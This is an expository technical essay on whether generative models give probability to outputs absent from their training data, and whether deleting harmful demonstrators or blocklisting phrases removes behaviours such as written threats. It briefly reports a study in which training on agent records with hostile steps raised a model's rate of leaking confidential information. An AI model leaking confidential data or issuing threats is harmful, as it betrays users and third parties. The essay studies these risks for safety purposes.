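# Probability that generative models assign outside the support of their training data

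## Support, demonstrators and what deletion is supposed to remove

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or actions after training on a large collection of examples. Most text models train mainly on human writing, such as forum posts, letters, novels and computer code. A demonstrator is a person whose recorded behavior or text is in the training data, and an imitation learner is a model trained to predict or reproduce what demonstrators would do. The model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and draws from them, so it can write sentences that no demonstrator wrote. How much probability it assigns to such sentences, and to which ones, is a statistical question with a practical use in AI safety.

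Some demonstrators threaten, defraud or manipulate other people, and a developer could delete everything they wrote from the training data. Developers already filter by content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual material and sensitive personal information, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical text as a stand-in for any unwanted capability. Deleting everything a person wrote goes further. The hope is that, because an imitator does only what humans do, it can behave no worse than the worst humans in its training data, so removing them lowers that limit. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a version of the premise, but the step about removal goes beyond it. Whether the whole claim holds depends on whether "limit" refers to which outputs are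 possible or to how probable they are.

What the developer deletes also matters. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) further trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of software agents at work, some with hostile steps such as shutting down another agent's process. The rate at which the model leaked confidential information in a test scenario rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. Dixit then had a second model strip every hostile step from the records and repeated the training, which gave a rate of 24.6%. Training on records that contained no hostile steps from the start gave 15.5%. Stripping out steps leaves the rest of a hostile agent's record in the data, whereas deleting a demonstrator removes the whole record, so the 15.5% is probably the better guide to the effect of deleting people. The experiment covers one model and one prompt for the leaking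 scenario, and its demonstrators were machines, so the sizes of these effects should not carry much weight.

### Text as a probability distribution

A string is a finite sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) from a fixed vocabulary. A probability distribution over text gives every string a number, zero or larger, and the numbers add up to one. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) defines a language model as such a distribution.

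Nobody can write down a number for every string, so practical models are autoregressive: they compute the probability of the next token given the tokens so far. The probability of a string y with tokens y₁ to y_T is then a product, which *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) gives in the same form:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁) × p(end | y)

The probability a model assigns to a string is the product of the probabilities of each token, given the tokens before it, and the probability that the text then stops. If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probability of stopping after them is 0.9, the reply has probability 0.009. A string is impossible if any factor is zero and otherwise possible, however small the product.

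A language model can assign probability to sequences that never end. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a series of coin tosses that continues with heads forever if the first toss is heads, but may stop at any later toss if the first is tails. Half of the probability then belongs to an infinite sequence, and the finite strings share the other half. Cotterell and colleagues also show that neural models with bounded internal representations do not lose probability to infinite sequences, so the rest of the discussion assumes that the probabilities of the finite strings sum to one.

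### Three supports

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability. When people ask whether something is "in the distribution", they may mean the support of the finite training sample, of the population it came from, or of the trained model.

The demonstrator population is the full distribution of behavior from which a developer draws the training sample. It is a mixture of each demonstrator's personal distribution over outputs, weighted by how much of the text that person supplies. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, uses a mixture of the same form for the style of a trained model, p(y) = Σ w p(y), with one term per author. The person who writes a text need not be the character who speaks in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate fictional characters and AI systems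 as well as the real humans in their data. For example, a novelist who has never threatened anyone can write a convincing blackmailer, so deleting the real blackmailers from the population still leaves a demonstrator who can produce blackmail.

An example with invented numbers shows how the supports differ. Ana supplies half of all messages from lenders to friends who are late with a repayment, Ben supplies 40% and Carl 10%. The developer collects 20 of these messages.

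| Reply | Ana | Ben | Carl | Population | Sample of 20 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rush. | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Please pay by Friday. | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Pay today or I tell your boss. | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pay today or I tell your wife. | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Pay today or I tell your landlord. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

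The sample contains three different replies, the population four and the model five. The threat about the wife is missing from the sample by chance, since 20 draws will miss a reply of probability 0.01 about 82% of the time. The model still gives it some probability, because "boss" has appeared after "or I tell your" and "wife" appears in similar positions in other text. This is ordinary generalization, and without it a model could only repeat its training data. The same generalization leads the model to give probability 0.01 to the threat about the landlord, which none of the three authors would ever send. That 0.01 is the model's off-support mass, the total probability it gives to outputs that have zero probability in the population.

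Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) built a theory on this separation in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They write K for the set of valid strings and S for the training sample, and they ask whether a generator's support can come to match exactly the strings in K that are missing from S. (Their error measure also counts repeating a training string as a mistake, which is stricter than needed here.) They prove that this is impossible for most collections of candidate languages and a large class of generators that includes next-token predictors. For these collections, any such generator that covers everything valid will also produce something invalid. Matching becomes possible if the learner also receives negative examples, meaning strings marked as lying outside K.

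Deletion supplies no negative examples. If the developer removes Carl, the sample contains no threats about a boss, a wife or a landlord, and nothing in it distinguishes replies the developer removed from replies nobody happened to send. The theorem concerns infinite languages and ever-growing samples, so it gives no numerical estimate for any real model. But it does show the problem with deletion, which is that a reply's absence from the data is weak evidence that the reply is forbidden.

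### Log loss and the two directions of KL divergence

The training objective explains part of why a model's support is wider than the population's. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average log loss over the sample. The log loss on a string y is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives the string. It is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The model in the table has an average log loss of 0.88 nats on its 20 replies. A model that copied the sample's frequencies exactly would reach 0.86, the lowest possible average on that sample, but it would have infinite loss on the first message that threatened to tell a wife, because it gives that message probability zero.

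Cotterell and colleagues point out that assigning zero probability to a string in the data makes the loss infinite, while the loss contains no term for strings that do not occur. Minimizing it therefore favors models that spread some probability everywhere, including on gibberish. The softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, has the same effect because it never outputs an exact zero. Spreading probability does raise the loss, because probabilities add up to one and any probability given to the landlord threat has to come from other replies. A mass of 0.01 raises the loss by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats.

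KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q it is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)), with the average taken under P, the one named first:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

The table gives a divergence of 0.011 nats with the population first and the model second, nearly all of it due to the landlord threat. With the order reversed, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives probability 0.01 to a reply that has probability zero in the population. Someone who saw only the first number would call the imitation close to perfect.

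Minimizing log loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence with the data distribution as the first argument, since the two differ by a constant that does not depend on the model. Putting the model first would favor a model that omits some real replies over one that invents new ones, and omission sounds like the safer error. But calculating that divergence requires the population's probability for each string the model generates, and a developer has only samples from the population.

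### Thresholds, and behaviors as sets of strings

The support of a distribution includes every output with positive probability, whether that probability is 0.3 or 10⁻³⁰⁰. A bell curve gives positive density to every real number, so its support excludes nothing. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, therefore use the ε-support, the set of outputs whose probability or density is at least some small threshold ε. They trained a diffusion model, which generates outputs by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, on 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centered on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Among 100 million numbers that the model then produced, some fell between the peaks. The true density at 1.5, ten standard deviations from the nearest center, is lower than at the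 peaks by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. So 1.5 is in the support of the training distribution but outside its ε-support for any sensible ε.

Text adds a further complication, because the probability of a string shrinks with its length. A 100-token message in which every token has probability one half has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a courteous letter and a detailed extortion letter both fall below any threshold anyone would choose. Safety also seldom depends on one exact wording. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) notes that many strings can express the same idea equally well, so the probability a language model assigns to one of them is a poor measure of the probability it assigns to the idea.

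A behavior, such as threatening someone, is a set of strings, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in the set. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses the same idea in the form of a yes/no test on each output. In the table, the set of threats has probability 0.05 in the population and 0.07 in the model. With ε at 0.05, no single threat is in the model's ε-support, but 7% of its messages are threats, so the total probability of the set is what should be compared with ε.

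A behavior is much harder to remove than a sentence because it leaves the support only if every string that demonstrates it has probability zero. A developer who managed to block all three threats in the table would still have to block others, such as "Pay today or I ring your boss."

### Possible or merely improbable

The limit could mean that after deletion no threatening string has positive probability, or that the total probability of all threatening strings stays below a stated number. The example contradicts the first claim even before any deletion, since the model can already send a threat that none of its authors would send. The second claim could still be true for some useful number, but it is meaningless unless that number is given.

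*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* explains that a behavior with a probability far below 1/n almost never appears in n samples, so testing cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰, or either from zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the practical consequence that a model can pass a small trial and still produce dangerous answers over billions of requests.

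*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a theoretical learner that holds a collection of candidate models of its demonstrator and updates their weights as it observes more. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the learner hands the decision to the real demonstrator. As long as the true demonstrator is among the leading candidates, the learner never chooses an action on its own with more probability than the demonstrator would, so an action that the demonstrator never takes stays at zero. The guarantee is looser for events that are rare but possible. They remain unlikely, but the bound on their probability falls only as a power of a logarithm while the demonstrator's probability falls toward zero, so a one-in-a-billion event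 may become far more likely than that.

All of this assumes that the candidates include the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. A language model trained on log loss also lacks the other safeguards. It does not take the lowest of several estimates, and it has no demonstrator to consult when the estimates disagree.

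## Why softmax models and smoothed densities never assign zero probability

The cautious learner that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe can assign zero probability to an action its demonstrator never takes, but an ordinary language model cannot assign zero probability to any token because its probabilities come from softmax.

### The softmax floor

The scores that go into softmax are called logits, and a language model computes one for every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit z and divides by the total:

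p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Every power of e is positive, so every token gets some probability. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a program sampling from these probabilities may therefore pick a token other than the top one.

How small the probability can become depends on two numbers, the vocabulary size V and the gap Δ between the largest and smallest logits. The denominator has V terms, none larger than e^(z_max), so it is at most V × e^(z_max). The numerator is at least e^(z_max − Δ). Dividing one by the other gives

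p_i ≥ e^(−Δ) / V

With V = 50,000 and Δ = 30, the floor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ per token. Twenty such tokens in a row have a probability of about 10⁻³⁵⁵, which is below the smallest positive value a 64-bit floating-point number can hold, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. Programs therefore add log probabilities instead, which here sum to about −816 nats. The model can still generate the string, because it samples one token at a time and doesn't need to compute the product.

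A token's probability reaches the floor only when almost all the other tokens share the highest logit. If a single token takes most of the probability, as often happens, the denominator is close to e^(z_max) and the least likely token has a probability of about e^(−Δ), which is 50,000 times the floor. Many programs also divide the logits by a temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap from 30 to 60 and lowers the floor to about 2 × 10⁻³¹, which is still positive.

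A gap of 30 is probably an overestimate. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits of ten small language models while the models read passages from ten books. The r-th largest logit was close to μ − α ln r, where μ depends on the context and α was usually between 1.4 and 1.7. Extending this formula to rank 50,000 gives a gap of 15 to 18 nats. With α = 1.5, the lowest-ranked token would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But they fitted only the top 2,000 ranks, so the extension could be badly wrong for tokens that training text almost never contains.

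Some of the token strings that receive probability could not occur in any training set. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always cuts a given text in the same way. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes the word "than" as one token, so the spelling "tha" + "n" never appears in its training data. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that a softmax model still gives positive probability to every such spelling, and that even a phrase as short as "Hello, world" has hundreds of them. A program can easily identify these strings by turning the tokens back into characters, tokenizing the characters again and checking whether the same tokens come out. No comparable test identifies the strings that only a deleted demonstrator would have written.

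### Why the gap stays finite

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) proves that Δ cannot grow without limit as a text gets longer in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, so the floor does not fall toward zero. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and a finite vocabulary supplies only finitely many of these. Each layer then takes weighted averages of the vectors, with weights that add up to one. An average cannot lie farther from zero than the farthest vector that goes into it, however long the text is. The layer also applies a continuous function to each vector, and a continuous function maps a closed and bounded set to another closed and bounded set. Since the number of layers is fixed, the final vectors for texts of every length lie in one bounded region.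 Each logit is the product of such a vector with a fixed vector for the token, so a single Δ covers all contexts.

The same floor applies to the special token that ends a text. If the model stops with probability at least c at every step, the chance that it continues past n tokens is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. A model is called tight if it gives infinite strings zero total probability, so by this argument every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. The bound is weak in practice, since with c at 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ it allows a 50% chance that a text continues past 3 × 10¹⁷ tokens.

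A model can have a positive chance of stopping at every step and still not be tight. Du and colleagues constructed a small recurrent network whose internal state grows by one with each token it reads. After t tokens, it stops with probability 1/(eᵗ + 1), which is always positive but shrinks so fast that about 30% of the total probability goes to the text that never ends. They also proved that models built from word counts are tight when fitted to a corpus by maximum likelihood, although such models give probability zero to most strings. Tightness requires only that the probabilities of all finite texts add up to one, so a model can be tight whether or not it gives some strings probability zero.

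### How training treats unlikely tokens

Training could in principle widen the gap until the floor no longer mattered, but the gradient of log loss does little to widen it once a wrong token's probability is small. If t is the token that comes next, the derivative of the loss is p_t − 1 with respect to the logit of t, and p_j with respect to the logit of any other token j. Each training example therefore pushes a wrong token's logit down in proportion to that token's current probability. A token with probability 10⁻¹⁰ gets a downward push of 10⁻¹⁰, but if it is the correct next token in a later example, the loss is 23 nats and the upward push is almost 1.

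Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, followed this process in a case where the truth contains exact zeros. They trained a tiny transformer to add numbers modulo 31, so each question had one right answer and thirty wrong ones. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters, the right answer's lead over all the wrong ones combined stopped growing at about 18 nats, leaving the wrong answers a total probability of roughly 10⁻⁸. The limit came from a balance between weight decay and a small constant, also about 10⁻⁸, in the training algorithm. Without weight decay, the lead kept growing. The number will not carry over to full-size language models, which face far messier data. But a model that has mastered a task can still leave some probability on answers that are never right, and the amount may depend on a setting unrelated to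 the data.

Unlike the addition model, a language model also has a reason to spread some probability over tokens that may be impossible. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) note in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that developers often show a model each text only once, so each update comes from text the model has not seen before. Identifying exactly which tokens are impossible is very hard for natural language, so they describe the trained model as the true distribution mixed with a small amount of a nearly uniform one.

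The softmax floor is too low for some mathematical purposes. To prove an upper limit on a model's loss on new text, researchers need the loss on any single token to be bounded, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would allow a loss of 41 nats. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) therefore replaces each probability p with (1 − α)p + α/V, where α is between 0 and 1 and V is the vocabulary size. With α = 0.01 and V = 50,000, every token has a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the loss on a token cannot exceed 15.4 nats.

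### Smoothing in models that count words

Smoothing, which gives every possible next word at least a little probability, is much older than neural language models. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word by counting how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in a corpus. Without smoothing, its estimates are zero for almost every combination of words, so its loss on new text is almost always infinite.

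Suppose a model looks back one word, "your" occurs ten times in an invented corpus, and only five words could ever follow it. The last four columns give four estimates of the probability of each word after "your".

| Next word | Count after "your" | Count in corpus | Different words before it | Unsmoothed | Add-one | Back-off | Kneser–Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boss | 6 | 40 | 4 | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0.550 | 0.580 |
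| friend | 3 | 60 | 8 | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.310 |
| wife | 1 | 40 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| landlord | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Angeles | 0 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.125 | 0.008 |

The unsmoothed estimate is the count divided by ten.

Add-one smoothing adds one to every count before dividing, so "landlord" gets 1/15. It works badly with a realistic vocabulary. With 50,000 possible words, it would add 50,000 invented observations to the ten real ones and give 99.97% of the probability after "your" to words that had never followed it.

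Back-off subtracts a small amount from each observed count, here 0.5, and gives the freed probability to the unseen words in proportion to how common they are in a shorter context. Here the shorter context is empty, so each unseen word's share depends on its count in the whole corpus. The freed probability is 0.15, and most of it goes to "Angeles", which is common only because "Los Angeles" is, even though "your Angeles" is nonsense.

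Kneser–Ney smoothing deals with this by replacing the corpus counts with the number of different words that each word follows. "Angeles" follows only "Los", while "landlord" follows three different words, so "landlord" gets three times the probability of "Angeles" despite being much rarer. The table uses the interpolated form, which also gives observed words a share of the freed 0.15. Chen and Goodman's *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* compares several earlier methods by their loss on test text, across different corpora and amounts of training data. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* reports that interpolated Kneser–Ney, or minor variations on it, outperforms the other techniques. All of the smoothed columns avoid zeros, but their probabilities for "your Angeles" differ by a factor of more than fifteen. The phrase has a count of zero in the data, so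 these differences come from the choice of method.

Assigning positive probability to every sequence helps a model score text but can make the text it generates worse. Hewitt and colleagues generated passages with and without uniform smoothing from a model that predicts each word from the previous four. The unsmoothed model wrote readable prose about a drone's flight controller. The smoothed model began a medical passage but soon lapsed into unrelated words and fragments. Once it drew a word that had never followed the previous four in training, its new context was absent from the training data, and it could draw only from the smoothing distribution.

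The add-one rule also appears in the theory of imitation learning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes a learner that copies an expert's choice of action in each situation. Its proof that the copy comes close to the expert, as measured by KL divergence with the expert first, needs a minimum probability for every action. For a finite number of situations and actions, the learner that results gives an action the probability

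(N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + A)

where N(s) is the number of times the expert was in situation s, N(s, a) is the number of times the expert then took action a, and A is the number of possible actions. An action that the expert never took gets 1/(N(s) + A). In a situation that the expert never faced, every action gets 1/A, so a robot with ten possible moves would choose among them at random.

### Densities for continuous data

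Images, sounds and movements are made of continuous quantities, for which a model assigns density instead of probability to each exact value. The kernel density estimate is a standard way to obtain one. It places a small curve, the kernel, on every data point and averages the curves. With bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernels the estimate from n data points x₁ to x_n is

f(x) = (1/n) Σ_i e^(−(x − x_i)² / 2h²) / (h√(2π))

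where h, the bandwidth, is the width of each curve. A bell curve never reaches zero, so f is positive everywhere.

Deleting a data point from a Gaussian kernel density estimate lowers the density at that point but never to zero. Suppose the data are 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, and the bandwidth h is 0.1. Deleting 3.0 lowers the density there from 1.3 to 9 × 10⁻⁷¹. With h = 0.2, the density falls from 0.66 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The remaining data are the same in both cases, so the difference of more than fifty orders of magnitude between the final densities comes from the bandwidth alone. Exact zeros would require a different kernel, such as a box that stops at a fixed distance from each point.

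Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, use the same kind of smoothing. During training, the developer shrinks each example slightly and adds Gaussian noise at many levels. Over the whole training set, the distribution of noisy examples at any one level is exactly a kernel density estimate, with the amount of noise as the bandwidth. The model learns to reverse this process. In the usual method of generation, each step estimates a slightly cleaner image and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise, so every possible image has positive density after any such step.

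The argument is weaker for the finished image. Many programs add no noise in the last step, and some add none after the start, so whether every image keeps a positive density depends on how the network maps noise to images. In practice, networks do produce outputs between training examples. In the experiment by Aithal and colleagues, the model produced numbers between the three peaks of its training data.

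### Rounding, and tokens that cannot rank first

Softmax can still output exact zeros on a computer, because number formats cannot represent arbitrarily small positive numbers. Programs usually subtract the largest logit before exponentiating, so a token whose logit is Δ below the largest gets the value e^(−Δ). The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so this value rounds to zero once Δ exceeds about 17 nats. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is about 103 nats, or about 88 on processors that treat the very smallest numbers as zero. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has a limit similar to that of 32-bit arithmetic. If the gaps of 15 to 18 nats estimated from the small models are right, the common 16-bit format would sometimes round the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero, but 32-bit arithmetic would not.

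Barron and colleagues show that when one token's logit exceeds the others by enough, a different rounding error makes its computed probability exactly 1. In *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Maaz (2026) derives the threshold for this as b × ln 2, where b is the number of significant binary digits. For 32-bit numbers, b is 24 and the threshold is 16.6 nats. The other tokens keep their small positive probabilities, so this differs from rounding to zero, despite the similar numbers.

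Rounding can make a token unreachable even when its computed probability is above zero. Some programs choose a token by adding up the probabilities one at a time and stopping when the total passes a random number. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to a total already close to 1 leaves the total unchanged, so the program can never stop at that token. Maaz also gives a case where the probability itself is zero in 64-bit arithmetic, with two logits of 10³⁰⁸ and −10³⁰⁸, but no trained model has logits near that size.

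Zeros caused by rounding are useless as a safeguard. A token's probability rounds to zero when its logit is far enough below the highest logit in a given context, and the same token may be the most likely one in the next sentence. Changing the number format can also make a rounded probability nonzero again.

The size of a model's output layer can also prevent some tokens from ever ranking first. A model may have a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens but compute its logits from a vector of only 512 numbers, by taking the dot product of that vector with a fixed vector for each token. If one token's vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, and the layer adds no separate constant to each logit, then the token's logit is the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so some other token always scores at least as high. In *Low-Rank Softmax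 Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for tokens that can never rank first. They found some in 13 of the 143 translation models and in none of the seven language models, and almost all were noise, such as stray characters.

*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that a narrow output layer can still make any token the most probable, even though it cannot produce every distribution over the vocabulary. A vector of just two numbers is enough if, for example, the tokens' vectors are arranged on a circle, where none is an average of the others.

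A program that always picks the most probable token will never produce a token that cannot rank first. Softmax still gives that token a positive probability, which could in principle be close to one half, so the token remains in the model's support and random sampling can produce it.

### Support without a threshold

Suppose a developer trains one softmax model on every demonstrator and another on a filtered population without the worst ones. Leaving aside rounding, both models give positive probability to every finite string of tokens, including every threat that a deleted demonstrator wrote. Deleting demonstrators therefore never removes a string from the model's support, and checking whether a string is in the support cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

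The statement becomes informative once someone names a threshold ε. Suppose the imitation learner with the add-one rule learns from 1,000 demonstrations in a situation with ten possible actions, and 50 of the demonstrations show a harmful action. The learner takes that action about 5% of the time. If the developer deletes those 50 demonstrations, the rate falls to 1 in 960, or about 0.1%. The deletion removes the action from the ε-support if ε is 1%, but not if ε is 0.01%.

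## Decoding rules and output layers that do assign zero

A decoding rule turns a model's probabilities into a choice of the next token. Many decoding rules truncate, meaning they set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to exactly zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. Some models instead have an output layer that produces zeros. Both methods remove strings from the support of the model's distribution, so either could in principle remove a behavior.

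### Truncation as an attempt to recover the true support

Hewitt and colleagues justify truncation with their picture of a language model as the truth plus some smoothing. In a given context, the model gives token x the probability

p(x) = λ p*(x) + (1 − λ) q(x)

where p* is the true distribution, q gives every token roughly the same probability, and λ is a number close to 1 that depends on the context. A token that the true distribution excludes gets its probability from q alone, so it cannot have much more than (1 − λ)/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With λ = 0.8 and V = 50,000, that limit is 4 × 10⁻⁶. A rule that cut every token below the limit would leave only tokens from the true support. It would also cut some real but very rare tokens, because a token's true probability can be arbitrarily small.

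The demonstration with the model that predicts each word from the previous four shows why such small probabilities matter. When the smoothed model draws a word that never followed its context in training, it has no counts for its next four predictions. Those four draws are nearly uniform, and each probably creates another unseen context. If 1% of draws come from smoothing, only about 37% of 100-word passages contain none of them. A neural network probably recovers more easily, because it can treat an unseen context like similar ones from its training.

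The mixture formula is an idealization. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares the predictions of Pythia, a family of open research models, with next-token frequencies in their training corpus. It measures the distance between them by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. If λ were at least 0.8 everywhere, the model could never be more than 0.2 from the true distribution. The distance from the corpus frequencies was at most 0.0056 for 20% of the sampled contexts, but it was large for many others. Some of that distance comes from noise in the frequencies, since a context that occurs once has only one recorded continuation. But the models also did badly on frequent contexts with many plausible continuations, where the frequencies should be reliable.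 Hewitt and colleagues assume that such contexts have the least smoothing, which they say is probably their most tenuous assumption.

### Where the rules cut

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. When a document begins with "Donald", the language model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 keeps only that token and cuts every other continuation. After "My name", top-p with the same setting allows only "is", although "was" is also plausible. A token cut this way can have a probability of almost 4%, about 10,000 times what smoothing could supply under the formula.

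A fixed minimum probability ε, which Hewitt and colleagues call ε-sampling, avoids this problem but cuts too much after a word like "The", which thousands of tokens could follow. Their η-sampling therefore lowers the minimum when the model is uncertain:

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−h))

Here h is the entropy, the average of −ln p(x) under the model's distribution, and it is large when many tokens are plausible. With ε = 0.0009, the minimum stays at 0.0009 until the entropy passes 3.5 nats, then falls to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 7 nats. When Hewitt and colleagues asked people which of two endings more plausibly belonged to a document, 53% of the judgments favored η-sampling and 40% favored top-p. But keeping more tokens is not always better. For a prompt that listed countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, while η-sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern.

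These rules also cut words that people use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran five open models over human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and counted how often each rule would have cut the writer's next token. The rate was about 18% for top-k with k = 10, about 8% for top-p with p = 0.9, and 4.2% for ε-sampling with ε = 0.0003. Even at 4.2%, if the cuts were independent, only about 1.4% of 100-token human passages would contain no cut tokens. The true share is probably higher because, as Garcés Arias and colleagues point out, exclusions within a passage can depend on each other. But many ordinary passages must still be impossible under these rules, so the rules are a poor guide to what people would write.

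Whether a rule cuts a token can also depend on whether the program applies temperature before or after truncation, a choice unrelated to the training data. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, the temperature is 0.5, and top-p uses p = 0.95. If the program applies the temperature first, the probabilities become about 0.79, 0.20, 0.008 and 0.004, and top-p keeps two tokens. If it truncates first, it keeps three. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, truncates first by default. The order also matters for min-p sampling, which *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes as keeping every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026),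 in *Min-k Sampling*, avoid this dependence by looking for a sharp drop in the sorted logits, whose position does not change with temperature.

### Output layers with exact zeros

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, explain why softmax never reaches zero by describing it as the distribution p over tokens that maximizes Σ p_i z_i − Σ p_i ln p_i, where z_i is the logit of token i. The slope of p ln p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so raising a token's probability slightly above zero always increases the total, however low its logit. Replacing p ln p with p²/2, whose slope at zero is zero, removes this effect, so tokens with low enough logits get zero probability.

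The result is sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, write as

p_i = max(z_i − τ, 0)

where τ is the one number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the logits for "boss", "wife" and "landlord" are 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5. Softmax gives them 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. For sparsemax τ is 0.5, and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and exactly 0. Entmax is a family of functions with a parameter α that runs from softmax at α = 1 to sparsemax at α = 2. For any α above 1 it can produce exact zeros.

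Developers cannot train an output layer that assigns zeros with log loss, because the loss becomes infinite whenever the correct token gets probability zero. Martins and Astudillo designed a replacement loss whose derivative has the same form as that of log loss with softmax. Training therefore still raises the score of a correct token at full strength when its probability is zero, and stops lowering the score of a wrong token once its probability reaches zero.

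Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, used the entmax version of this loss to train GPT-2 medium further on encyclopedia articles and books. On one set of articles, entmax kept an average of 2,532 of the 50,257 tokens at each step, against 562 for top-p. Human judges rated its stories more engaging than those from top-p, at an average of 3.6 against 3.2 out of 5, and about equally fluent. But the model needs to be trained with entmax. When Martins and colleagues applied entmax to a model trained with ordinary log loss, its perplexity (e raised to the average log loss, so lower is better) rose from 13.2 to 20.7 on the same articles.

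Zeros also make evaluation harder, because they can make the perplexity infinite. The perplexities above come from adding a small constant to every probability and rescaling, so they describe a smoothed copy of the model. For truncated models, researchers often report the perplexity of the full softmax distribution, although the program never samples from it.

More recently, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) and *EntmaxKV* (2026) apply entmax to attention, the step in which a transformer weighs the earlier tokens. A zero in attention makes the network ignore an earlier token, but every possible next token still has a positive probability if the last layer is softmax.

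### Grammars, blocklists and safety filters

A developer can also choose which tokens get zero probability. In grammar-constrained decoding, the program works out at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid string, such as well-formed code, and sets the probability of all others to zero. A blocklist sets a token's probability to zero when the token would complete a forbidden phrase. Neither method requires retraining, and a grammar guarantees the form of the output. But any test text that breaks the rules has infinite loss, and rescaling the remaining probabilities at each step can distort the probabilities of whole strings.

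The five replies to a late borrower show the distortion. The trained model gives the three threats probabilities of 0.045 (boss), 0.015 (wife) and 0.01 (landlord), or 0.07 in total. Suppose a blocklist forbids "Pay today or I tell your boss." The program can enforce it only at the last word, after the model has written "Pay today or I tell your". The probability of "boss" then passes to the other two words, which raises the threat to tell the wife to 0.042 and the threat to tell the landlord to 0.028, so the total stays at 0.07. If the program instead drew complete replies and rejected the forbidden one, the total would fall to 0.026.

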